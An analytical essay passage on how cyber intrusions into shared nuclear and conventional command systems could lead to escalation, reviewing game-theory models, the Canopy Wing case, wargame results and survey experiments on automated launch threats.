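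*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes three ways such an attack could lead towards nuclear war. One is crisis instability, a country's fear of losing its nuclear forces to a first strike. It applies mainly to China and Russia, since the United States has little reason at present to think that either could disarm it. The other two, which Acton was the first to identify, could lead even a country with secure nuclear forces to escalate.

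He calls one of them "misinterpreted warning". It could happen like this:

1. Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war, and missile defences in Europe are shooting down Russia's conventional missiles.
2. Russia attacks the American early-warning satellites that help those defences.
3. The same satellites would give the first warning of a nuclear attack on the United States.
4. Washington, losing its nuclear warning in the middle of a war, wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is coming.
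5. It threatens to use nuclear weapons, or bombs anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia, and Moscow has to guess what it will do next.

Acton said in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that to Americans "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war".

If a war turns nuclear, the United States plans to destroy as many enemy weapons as it can before they are fired, and to intercept some of the rest. This would require excellent sensors and communications, for instance to find missiles that move around on trucks. If an enemy such as Russia starts destroying those sensors and links, American leaders may correctly believe that it has no plan to use nuclear weapons soon, but still fear that they could no longer limit the damage if it used them next week. That fear would give them a reason to act before this "damage-limitation window" closes.

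Most specialists doubt that the United States could disarm Russia or China, though this argument seems to assume that it could. Acton shares their doubt and added a preface to say so. He thinks the operations would almost certainly fail, but that leaders in a large war might be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how unlikely it was to work.

With cyber operations, these errors are easier to make. A missile strike on a radar is plainly an attack, but code on the radar's computer might be there to copy data or to shut the radar down later. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that the network's operator often cannot tell which. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) reports that China seems particularly worried about cyber operations against shared systems. According to *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*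 (Acton, 2020), fear of such operations could by itself press a state to use its weapons before it loses them.

### Why would anyone fire?

Kroenig and Massa (2021) argue in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* that this literature exaggerates the danger. They say it seldom explains why a leader would launch. When it does, the explanation is usually "use it or lose it", which they call a false dilemma. A leader who feared for the country's nuclear forces could also negotiate, surrender, fight back with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea, put bombers on alert or make nuclear threats. Any of these would be better than firing at an enemy that could fire back, since that would invite the attack the leader feared.

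They add that the defender would often have no time to fire. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour and detected 100 kilometres away arrives in six minutes. In that time the defender would have to identify it, decide whether to fire and get an order to its missiles. This is a good argument about stealth bombers, but it has little bearing on computer intrusions, which can go undetected for months.

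Kroenig and Massa also suggest that sharing systems may make war less likely. Sharing gives an attacker more targets to destroy in a disarming strike, and fear of escalation may deter enemies from attacking shared systems. This restraint depends on the enemy knowing which systems are shared. Avin and Amadae warn that an attacker may not know that a satellite or logistics network has a nuclear role, and AI could make such ignorance more common. Software that searches thousands of networks for any it can enter may get into one that no officer would have chosen to attack.

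The historical record partly supports Kroenig and Massa. Soviet fighters fought American bombers of nuclear-capable types over Korea. India used nuclear-capable Mirage jets against Pakistani forces in 1999 and again in later clashes. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States wrecked Iraq's command system, and Saddam Hussein still did not use his chemical weapons. None of these episodes led to the escalation that the theory might predict. But nearly all of them involve aircraft, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that nobody has ever made a blinding attack on a nuclear state's command system. Nuclear powers have also never fought a large war that could test either view.

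A paper from the research firm NSI (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. It judged that attacks on shared command systems early in a conventional war could very conceivably lead to unintended nuclear escalation.

### Foreign code in a relay satellite's network

To compare the two views, suppose China and the United States are fighting a conventional war at sea. American engineers discover foreign code in the ground network that controls a communications satellite. The code has not yet done anything.

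The satellite belongs to the Advanced Extremely High Frequency system, which carries both conventional and nuclear messages. The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War* quotes Acton's warning that just four of these satellites would become the only American ones able to send nuclear orders. The United States had two separate satellite systems for this in the 1980s and 1990s. By 2020, it had launched only six of the new satellites.

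China might want to read the fleet's messages, cut the fleet off before an attack, or block a nuclear launch order. An automated search may also have broken into the satellite without anyone in Beijing knowing about its nuclear role. The code would look much the same in every case.

How alarmed the Americans should be depends on how common such intrusions are. Suppose that before the discovery they put the chance that China is preparing a nuclear attack at one in a thousand, and that if it were, they would find code like this 90% of the time. If they would find it half the time anyway, because China spies on everything, Bayes' rule gives

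(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.5) ≈ 0.002

and they have learned almost nothing. If they would otherwise find such code only 1% of the time, the answer is about 0.08, or one in twelve. These numbers are invented, but they show why Acton wants officials to understand that an attack on a shared system may have a conventional purpose. They also suggest that AI could have a calming effect, by making intrusions so common that finding one means little. The drawback is that a real preparation for nuclear war would then be easier to dismiss.

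Even at one in twelve, Kroenig and Massa are surely right that the president would not launch. American submarines could still retaliate, and aircraft could relay the order if the satellite failed. Engineers could move the traffic elsewhere and clean the network while diplomats warned Beijing. It is very hard to see how this discovery would lead directly to an American nuclear strike.

Most of Acton's mechanisms involve smaller steps. The United States might launch more command aircraft, or bomb a site in China from which it expected an attack on its remaining satellites. If some officers believed they would soon lose the chance to limit damage, they would press for further action. China might respond by moving its missiles into tunnels and its submarines out to sea, which Kroenig and Massa recommend as safer than firing. But Acton and colleagues fear that the United States would interpret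 those movements as preparations to fire, despite China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

The two sides of this debate disagree less about leaders' first decision than about later ones. Kroenig and Massa show that leaders would have better choices than a nuclear strike, but several of those choices would frighten the adversary. They accept that higher alert levels could plausibly lead to an accidental detonation, and say that this may deserve more study.

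The timing of the discovery could matter as much as the code. Chinese spies might have planted it years earlier, in peacetime. If the Americans had found it then, they would probably have removed it and complained. But if the war prompted them to search their networks with AI for the first time, they might find several years' worth of espionage in the same week, and would have to decide quickly how much of it was new.

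## What doubt about command systems does to deterrence

The fourth premise is that doubt about whether command systems are sound weakens deterrence, but the effect depends on who has the doubt and whether it is justified. If American engineers found, in a single week, foreign code that had accumulated in their networks over years, they would at least know that the networks were vulnerable, but the victim of a more careful intrusion might never find out.

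### Who has the doubt

A government's doubts about its own forces can make a crisis either calmer or more dangerous. From 1981 to 1989 the Soviet and East German intelligence services ran Project RYaN, a joint system for spotting signs that the West was about to launch a nuclear first strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes it as one part of the Soviet response to a feared "decapitation" strike, which would kill the leaders before they could order retaliation. A government with such fears can avoid confrontation because it believes it is weaker than it had thought. It can also raise its alert level, let officers fire without further orders, or fire first.

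Deterrence can also weaken if a rival doubts a state's command systems. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American launch orders would not get through, American threats would worry them less, even if every communication link worked perfectly. They might believe this because China had planted code in American systems and wrongly expected it to work. Washington might not realise that its threats had become less effective.

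An attacker may have secretly disabled part of the victim's nuclear forces. Neither side then has any doubt, because the attacker knows those forces won't work and the victim still believes they will. Lindsay listed 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and judged this one the most dangerous, though very hard to bring about. Most of the others require somebody to panic or misread the situation, but hidden sabotage could lead even clear-headed leaders into a war.

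### Display and concealment

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, explain the danger by comparing how much nuclear and cyber weapons depend on secrecy. A nuclear missile loses little of its effectiveness when an enemy learns about it, because the enemy still can't stop every missile and one can destroy a city. The Soviet Union could therefore parade its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. Each superpower knew roughly what a war would do to it, which made it easier to see when compromise was better than fighting.

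A computer attack usually stops working once the victim understands it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but within weeks of its discovery engineers had patched the flaws it exploited. A government that threatens a rival with such a weapon has to give enough detail to be believed, but the rival can use that detail to repair the flaws. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

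According to one theory, many wars happen because the two sides disagree about who would win. Secret sabotage of a command system could create such a disagreement. Suppose two states are quarrelling over something worth 100 points to each. Each expects an even chance of winning a war and would lose 20 points from the fighting, win or lose. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 points to each, and both would prefer any division that gives them more than that. Now one state secretly sabotages the other's command system. It expects a 95% chance of winning and a loss of only 5 points from the fighting, so it will refuse anything less than 95 − 5 = 90 points. The victim, unaware of the sabotage, still wants at least 30. No division of 100 points can satisfy both. If the saboteur revealed the sabotage to justify its demand, the victim would repair its system and still want at least 30.

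The same thing can happen in brinkmanship, where each side raises the risk of war hoping the other will back down. The attacker sees no need to back down, and the victim holds out longer than it would if it knew how weak it was. The victim's allies may also take risks because they believe a working nuclear force protects them.

The outcome changes if the target notices something. The table gives Gartzke and Lindsay's expectations for a nuclear crisis.

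| What the target detects | If nobody has broken in | If an attacker has broken in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence works as usual | War becomes more likely |
| A problem it cannot fix in time | The rival can bluff, or the target may fire early | The attacker can extract concessions, or the target may fire early |
| A problem it fixes | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

Most earlier writers worried about the pressure to "use it or lose it" in the middle row. Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about an undetected intrusion, because a government that discovers one learns it is weaker than it thought and might compromise. But it could withdraw any concessions once it had fixed the problem.

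They think the most dangerous pairing is a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state has the skill to break into the weak one's command systems, and a strong motive to do so, because it has a better chance of destroying a small arsenal than a large one. The weak state may go to the brink of war because it believes its few weapons will protect it.

Display and concealment are less distinct than this account suggests, because a state can reveal that a capability works while hiding how. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe how the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked, while feeding it false information about how they did. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, adds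 that states are more willing to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, writes that states may also reveal one to reduce risk in a brinkmanship crisis.

This probably helps less with computer intrusions than with aircraft. The Soviet Union could not take an American bomber apart, but if an attacker demonstrated an intrusion by switching off a launch console, the victim's engineers could examine the console. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for an exception where the attacker has hidden something in hardware that would take a long time to replace.

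Secrecy can also keep the attacker's own leaders from knowing about an intrusion. Green and Long report that the United States restricts its most sensitive programmes so tightly that even in classified war games, many players learn only that some capability exists and are asked to trust that it works. One American wargamer called this "magic pixie dust". A president who has never heard of an intrusion can't become bolder because of it. Gartzke and Lindsay recommend that the president and the defence secretary understand and authorise every operation against a rival's nuclear command. That would give elected leaders more control over a dangerous activity, but according to their own theory, the president would also learn that it was safe to stand firm.

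### Canopy Wing

The best-known example of a hidden attack on nuclear command is Canopy Wing, a reported American programme from the early 1980s. According to the documents that Gartzke and Lindsay summarise, it included microscopic carbon fibres to short-circuit communications equipment, jamming just before an attack to prevent a counterattack, and precision weapons to destroy command bunkers. It also included computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

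Gartzke and Lindsay infer that Canopy Wing was meant to support a first strike. Jamming alone would not have achieved much, because the Soviet Union would soon have restored its communications and then expected an attack. The United States would also have had only one chance, since the Soviet repairs would have made much of the American intelligence useless. Canopy Wing relied on electronic warfare and ordinary weapons, but Gartzke and Lindsay think computer intrusions could now do many of the same jobs more quietly.

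The evidence about Canopy Wing is thin. The public description goes back to East German intelligence, which obtained classified documents, allegedly from a source in NATO. Gartzke and Lindsay call the details "sketchy", and Green and Long write that the United States "allegedly" developed the programme. *The Nation* in the Los Angeles Times (1989) repeated a New York Times report that James Hall, a US Army warrant officer who spied for the Soviet bloc, had ruined a programme that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and was aimed at weak links in Soviet communications. That report did not name Canopy Wing, though later accounts include it among the secrets Hall sold.

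The sources also differ on what happened next. Lindsay (2020), in *Digital Strangelove*, says that the Soviets learned of the programme from a well-placed spy in NATO and changed their communications protocols. Green and Long say only that the Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses in their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether the programme would have worked or for how long.

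If the accounts are roughly right, Canopy Wing is good evidence for the first half of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, because the United States had a strong reason to hide the capability and the Soviet Union could remove much of its value once it knew. It does not support the second half, that a hidden advantage makes its owner bolder, since none of these accounts describes an American leader taking a harder line in a crisis because of it. The programme did frighten Warsaw Pact officials, who recalled that news of it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines", according to Lindsay.

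### How sure an attacker has to be

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a hidden advantage could make an attacker bolder, but they do not calculate how large the advantage would have to be. In *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, written at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Soper (2017) expresses part of their argument mathematically.

Soper started from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Two states in a nuclear crisis each choose whether to stand firm or submit. The first letter in each cell of the table is the state's payoff and the second is its rival's.

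| | Rival stands firm | Rival submits |
|---|---|---|
| **State stands firm** | *d*, *d* | *w*, *s* |
| **State submits** | *s*, *w* | *c*, *c* |

Here *w* is the payoff for winning, *c* for a compromise, *s* for submitting while the rival stands firm, and *d* for nuclear war. Each state prefers them in that order, so *w* > *c* > *s* > *d*.

Soper then added left-of-launch attacks. Let *p* be the probability that a state's attack makes its rival's weapons fail. If the rival stands firm, the state can expect

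standing firm: *pw* + (1 − *p*)*d*

submitting: *pc* + (1 − *p*)*s*

Submitting brings *c* when the rival's weapons fail, because Soper treats a state whose attack has failed as though it had submitted too. Standing firm is the better choice if

*p*(*w* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*s* − *d*)

The left side is the gain from winning instead of compromising, multiplied by the chance that the sabotage works. The right side is the extra loss from war compared with submitting, multiplied by the chance that it fails. The two sides are equal at the threshold

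*p*\* = (*s* − *d*) / ((*s* − *d*) + (*w* − *c*))

Above *p*\*, the state does better by standing firm, whatever its rival does. The formula stays the same if the rival can also carry out left-of-launch attacks.

Suppose *w* = 10, *c* = 0, *s* = −10 and *d* = −1000, so that backing down is unpleasant but war is a catastrophe. Then

*p*\* = 990 / (990 + 10) = 0.99

An attacker with these payoffs has to be 99% sure of disabling its rival's weapons. Even a 90% chance, which most military planners would consider very good, is far too low.

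Now suppose *w* = 100, *c* = 0, *s* = −900 and *d* = −1000. These payoffs might describe a dictator who expects to be overthrown and killed after backing down. The threshold becomes

*p*\* = 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5

and an even chance is enough. Soper expects real nuclear crises to look more like the first case. That is reassuring about most pairs of nuclear states, but less so about a leader whose own survival depends on winning.

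### Below the threshold

If neither side reaches the threshold, the game is still chicken. It has three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own strategy alone. In two of them, one state stands firm and the other submits, so there is no war. In the third, called the mixed equilibrium, each state chooses at random and stands firm with probability 1 − *p*\*. The random choice is a simple way to represent a crisis in which neither side knows what the other will do, though governments do not actually decide on war at random.

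With the first set of payoffs, each state stands firm 1% of the time. The probability that both stand firm, which leads to war, is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

One might expect left-of-launch attacks to lower this figure, since they stop some weapons from firing. Suppose each side acquires a 50% chance of disabling the other's weapons. In the new mixed equilibrium each stands firm 2% of the time, because the other side's weapons are now less frightening. Both stand firm with probability 0.0004. Both sides' weapons then work in a quarter of those cases, so the chance of war is

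0.0004 × 0.25 = 0.0001

which is one in 10,000 again. A state in a mixed equilibrium has to be indifferent between standing firm and submitting, and with these payoffs it is indifferent when it has a 1% chance of meeting a rival that stands firm with weapons that work. If half the rival's weapons fail, the rival has to stand firm twice as often to keep that chance at 1%. Soper proved that the two effects cancel exactly for any pair of probabilities below the threshold.

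But Soper counted only a "general nuclear exchange", in which both sides' weapons work. In half of the example's cases where both sides stand firm, exactly one side's weapons work. The chance that at least one country suffers a nuclear attack therefore rises from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000.

The omission matters even more if both sides are above the threshold and so stand firm every time. If each is 99.5% likely to disable the other, the probability of a war in which both sides' weapons work is 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000. Soper concluded correctly that a nuclear exchange becomes less likely in such cases, but there is also a chance of about 1% that only one country's weapons work.

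### A target that does not know

In Soper's basic model, when only one side is above the threshold, the other submits because both sides know the odds, and there is no war. After a secret attack, the target no longer knows the odds, which is the situation Gartzke and Lindsay fear. Soper did not calculate this case, but it can be calculated with a small extension of the model.

Under the first set of payoffs, an attacker that is 99.5% sure of disabling the target's weapons is above the 99% threshold, so it stands firm. The target wrongly thinks its weapons are secure and expects the attacker to give way, so it stands firm too. There is a 0.5% chance that the target's weapons work and both countries are destroyed, and a 99.5% chance that only the target is destroyed. If the target had known its weapons were vulnerable, it would have submitted, and neither country would have been attacked.

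The figure of 0.5% is right only if the attacker has judged its chances correctly. Lindsay lists overconfidence about a cyberattack's success as one route to escalation. In *Article Review 145*, a discussion of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) gives one reason to expect such overconfidence: a weapon so secret that its users never practise with it under realistic conditions may perform badly or not work at all. An attacker may have only an imperfect copy of its rival's command system to practise on. If its real chance of success were 90% rather than 99.5%, the chance of mutual destruction would be 10%. The attacker would value standing firm at about 5 points on average, when it was really worth −91.

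### When each side can only guess

Soper also studied a version in which each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. A state above the threshold is "strong" and always stands firm, while a state below it is "weak" and must guess whether its rival is strong. If a strong rival seems unlikely enough, the model has equilibria in which one side stands firm even when it is weak, while the other does so only when it is strong. If each side thinks its rival is likely enough to be strong, both sides submit when they are weak.

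Under the first set of payoffs in Soper's model, a weak state with almost no left-of-launch capability should stand firm as long as it puts the chance that its rival is strong below about 67%. A strong rival here has a 99.5% chance of disabling the weak state's weapons, and the rival stands firm only if it is strong. The 67% threshold looks much too high for a state that might lose nearly all its weapons.

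This follows from how the model scores defeat. If a state's weapons fail and its rival's work, the state receives *s*, the same payoff as if it had submitted, even though its rival has just fired nuclear weapons at it. A weak state therefore loses little more by standing firm than by giving way.

Later in the paper, Soper changed this scoring so that a state hit by its rival's weapons receives *d*, whether or not its own weapons worked. With that payoff, the weak state should stand firm only if it thinks the chance that its rival is strong is below 1%. This second figure is far more believable, because being bombed is worse than backing down. It also suggests that a state with even a small doubt about its own forces should be very cautious.

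The new scoring, however, makes a well-placed attacker bolder, because submitting now always brings *s*, with no chance of a compromise if the rival's weapons fail. If only the attacker has a left-of-launch capability, its threshold falls from 99% to about 98% with the first set of payoffs, and from 50% to about 9% with the second. The threshold still depends on how bad war is compared with backing down, but the particular numbers change with the scoring.

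Soper's model also limits each state to a single choice, so a state can't raise its alert level, watch how the other responds and then reconsider. The model leaves out the danger Schelling described, that a state might fire early because it fears losing its weapons. It therefore can't show whether a state's doubt about its own command systems would lead it to strike first.

Soper began to add detection. In one sketch, a defender watches a fixed number of routine command operations and raises the alarm if too many fail. Suppose 1% normally fail, and an intruder makes another 5% of the rest fail. If the defender watches 100 operations and raises the alarm at four or more failures, it will miss the intruder about 15% of the time and raise a false alarm about 2% of the time with no intruder. An intruder who interferes more is easier to catch. But Soper assumed that the intruder interferes as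 often in peacetime as in the crisis. If the intruder waits for the crisis, the defender will see only the usual 1% fail until then. Soper hoped to combine detection, secrecy and a longer crisis in one model, but left that for later.

### The case for doubt

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who can't credibly promise to start a war that would destroy their own country can still credibly do something that makes an unwanted war more likely, such as sending warships into disputed waters. The rival may back down because neither government fully controls what happens next. If so, an unreliable command system might make both sides more careful.

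The effect of doubt about a command system on deterrence depends on how rivals think the system might fail. A rival that thinks a state's weapons may not fire when ordered has less to fear from defying that state, so doubt about the "always" half of the always/never requirement weakens deterrence. Doubt about the "never" half, that weapons will never fire without an order, may strengthen deterrence because it gives the rival more to fear from any crisis. AI that its operators do not fully understand could cause both kinds of doubt at once.

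Soper's paper has a formula that helps to show the size of the second effect. A state's "resolve" is the greatest risk of war that it would accept in order to avoid submitting:

*R* = (*w* − *s*) / (*w* − *d*)

With the first set of payoffs, the state does better by giving way once the risk of launch exceeds 20/1010, or about 2%. If the rival's command system is so unreliable that every crisis carries a 1.5% risk of accidental launch, the state can accept only another 0.5%, so it will probably give way early or avoid the crisis altogether. But the risk that makes the state more cautious also accumulates. After 50 such crises, the chance of at least one accidental launch would be about 53%.

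Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, makes a different case for uncertainty in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). Many strategists fear that AI will help an attacker find every missile and submarine. Geist argues that AI can also help the defender deceive the attacker's sensors, so that the attacker can't be confident of a disarming strike.

The same reasoning applies to computer intrusions. Defenders already build "honeypots", fake systems that look valuable and trap intruders. An attacker that has to be 99% sure of success can't go ahead if it sees even a 2% chance that the network it has entered is fake. An attacker's doubt about its own sabotage is the kind of doubt that most clearly helps deterrence.

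*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of networks. If a nuclear force depends on a few central hubs, an attacker can be fairly sure what disabling them will do, and may be tempted to attack first. If orders and data can take many routes through many small hubs, the attacker can't predict how much damage it will do. But complexity also confuses the network's owner, and the article predicts that this will make accidental or unintended nuclear use more likely.

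Even Gartzke and Lindsay partly accept the case for doubt, writing that it isn't necessarily a problem if nuclear states fear that their deterrent is incomplete, since the fear may make them more careful. Like Kroenig and Massa, Lindsay thinks that a frightened target might back down instead of escalating. Researchers have also found little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent, which gives the optimists some support, though hardly any of those operations involved nuclear command.

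Gartzke and Lindsay reply that states whose forces an attacker has compromised will usually underestimate how vulnerable they are. This seems right about any particular intrusion, because the victim of a good one has no evidence of it. It is less convincing about the general danger, because a government that has read about an AI breaking into a well-defended network in a few hours has good reason to suspect its own network, whether or not anyone has broken in. If AI makes all nuclear governments more suspicious of their own systems, fewer of them will underestimate their vulnerability in the way Gartzke and Lindsay describe.

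The case for doubt also assumes that a worried government responds by taking fewer risks abroad, but *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* says that uncertainty about vulnerabilities can produce either complacency or anxiety. The paper describes false data as especially dangerous. If operators do not understand how an algorithm reaches its conclusions, they may respond to a small manipulation by distrusting all of the system's output, including a correct report that no missiles are coming.

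An anxious government could also give its submarine captains advance permission to fire if they lost contact for long enough. A rival that knew about the arrangement would gain much less from sabotaging the communications. But a captain whose radio had failed for an ordinary reason would have to decide whether the silence meant war.

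## What wargames and survey experiments have found

A government that distrusts its own command system might give its submarine captains advance permission to fire, back down, or strike first. Theory alone can't settle which is most likely, and there are hardly any public historical cases, so researchers have put people into imaginary crises to see what they do.

### A crisis over the Gray Region

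*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports how 580 people in 115 teams played a wargame about a nuclear crisis between 2018 and 2020. Some teams could launch cyberattacks on the rival's command system, or knew that the rival could launch them on theirs.

About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. About 16% claimed expertise in nuclear matters and 15% in cyber operations. According to *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, the players included weapons specialists at Sandia, naval officers in Norway and Argentina, technologists from Silicon Valley, and Indian and Pakistani experts meeting in Bangkok. The players received no pay.

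Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, is equally strong, and both have nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, Other State stirs up an uprising in the Gray Region, a border area of Our State, and declares that it now rules the region. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using nuclear weapons first. For each crisis, the team wrote a plan and selected any of sixteen actions, which ranged from economic incentives to a nuclear attack. Nobody played Other State or judged how a plan would have turned out.

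The organisers randomly varied whether each team had an exploit, meaning a way to attack Other State's command system, and whether Other State had one against the team. Teams with an exploit learned that it had a "high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams facing an exploit read nearly the same description, and learned that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. Teams that had no exploit, or no weakness, were told so.

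No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. The table shows the main differences between the groups.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command, second crisis | Nuclear attack, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weakness only | 28% | just over 30% (combined with the group below) | 0% |
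| Neither | 28% | just over 30% (combined with the group above) | 0% |

All the nuclear attacks came from the 50 teams with an exploit, about eight of which ordered one. None of the 23 teams with only a weakness did, though they should have fired most often if fear of losing their weapons made teams fire first. If having an exploit had made no difference, the chance that all eight attacking teams had an exploit would have been only about 1 in 270.

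The evidence for other gaps in the table is weaker. The gap between 21% and 11% is about five teams against three, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction roughly three times in ten. The difference in nuclear alerts in the first crisis could also easily be due to chance.

The exploit made teams more ambitious. In the second crisis, 43 teams described a counterforce plan, meaning a plan to disable or destroy the rival's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 meant to hack the command system, and 19 of those would have combined the hack with other attacks, such as air strikes. Many players thought hacking was less likely than open force to provoke Other State because it was covert.

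Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in exploits is a greater danger than fear of one's own weakness. The players' very different responses to two nearly identical descriptions are better evidence of overconfidence than their use of exploits, which the organisers had just described as likely to work. Most teams with an exploit trusted it enough to use it in the second crisis, but many teams with a weakness planned to repair it, although they did not know where it was. Nearly a third of the teams without an exploit still included one in their second plan, and many of these made it central.

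### What doubt did to the players

These results support one part of the fourth premise. Unlike the story of Canopy Wing, the wargame is evidence for Gartzke and Lindsay's claim that a hidden advantage makes an attacker bolder, at least among players. But it tests only the attacker's half of their theory, because no team faced an opponent that was unaware of its own weakness.

The results count against the idea that a state will fire first because it doubts its own command system. On the teams with only a weakness, 60% of players said after the first crisis that the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so after the second. One player reported "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". Players who hold back because they don't trust their own weapons are easier for a rival to coerce, so doubt can weaken deterrence even as it makes a nuclear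 war less likely.

The evidence for restraint comes mostly from what players said about themselves. None of the 23 teams with only a weakness fired, but no team without an exploit or a weakness fired either, so the weakness could not have lowered the rate of nuclear attacks below theirs. The sample was also small. Even if teams with only a weakness had a one-in-eight chance of firing, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 23 did.

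A weakness in their own system also did less to restrain teams that had an exploit. In the first crisis, 45% of teams with only an exploit used it, and teams with both were about half as likely to do so. In the second crisis, nearly all the teams with both used the exploit. One of them assumed that its own system was compromised and attacked Other State's to "buy time in preventing nuclear attack". This team felt the pressure to act early that Schelling described, but responded with a cyberattack rather than a missile.

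Schneider and colleagues made the exploit stronger than any that is likely in practice, except against a highly centralised command system with few backups. They did this to give cyber operations the best chance of having an effect. An intruder in a spare-parts database would have a far less powerful capability, so the wargame is weak evidence of how leaders would respond to a minor compromise.

### "Dead hand orders"

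Some teams responded to their weakness by planning to let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons, which is called predelegation, or to have a machine launch them. One team wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces", meaning orders that take effect if the leaders are cut off. Another team planned to announce to the world that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to retaliate if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. It put "announce" in quotation marks, so it may have been planning a bluff.

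In the first, milder crisis, one team authorised commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and it planned to tell Other State about the order. Such an order would be dangerous during an ordinary breakdown like the one in Wyoming in 2010, which officers might have mistaken for an attack.

Schneider and colleagues write that "many" teams turned to delegation or automation, but they give no rate for either in any of the four groups. The list of sixteen actions included neither, so they appear only where a team described them. Without a count, nobody can say how much more often teams with a weakness chose them than teams without one. The evidence is therefore weakest for what may be the most dangerous effect of doubt. Not every worried player wanted more automation. One said the weakness had encouraged both autonomous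 command and a return to analogue equipment.

### A threat that a computer will carry out

Some teams hoped that a dead hand would also deter Other State from hacking them. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested a related idea, that people find a nuclear threat more believable if a computer will carry it out. A leader may hesitate to start a war that would destroy the country, but a computer will not unless somebody has programmed it to. Automating the launch makes it harder to back down, like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

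In one survey experiment, people in Britain were asked to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In one version, a human controls the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is switched on.

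Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the public and on 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). For the second public sample, they removed a blunt sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The MPs also got this milder wording, and each read both versions of the threat. The table shows what changed when the threat was automated.

| Sample | Believed chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Believed chance of an accidental launch |
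|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

In the first sample, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the threat under human control. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported defying Putin, perhaps because Britain has promised to defend Estonia and some respondents thought he was bluffing.

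The MPs' answers are the hardest to explain. They put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39% in both versions, and they did not think an accident significantly more likely with the automated system. Yet fewer of them would defy Russia when the system was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a machine was involved, the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot show which is right.

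Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarised the results more simply in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for the magazine War on the Rocks, writing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first public sample clearly shows both effects. The second public sample shows the increase in credibility, and the sample of MPs shows the greater willingness to back down.

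Whether the threat was explicit also mattered more to the MPs than whether it was automated. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, included a vague warning from Putin that did not mention using nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under human control raised MPs' opposition to defying the threat by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat added another 0.18. A leader can therefore get most of the benefit by making the threat explicit, without the risk of an automated system starting a war by mistake.

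The experiment is about the launch decision, so it provides little direct evidence about AI in satellites or maintenance records. It is relevant to the "never" half of the always/never requirement, because doubt about that half may make a rival more likely to give way. In this scenario, however, the invader benefits. Fear of an accident does not make both sides equally careful if one is more willing to run the risk.

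The results also give states a bad incentive. A government that worries about its communications may automate retaliation so that an enemy cannot block it, then find that the system also makes its threats more effective. That effect depends on its rival believing that the system exists, which intelligence agencies confirmed for the British respondents.

### Believing the screen

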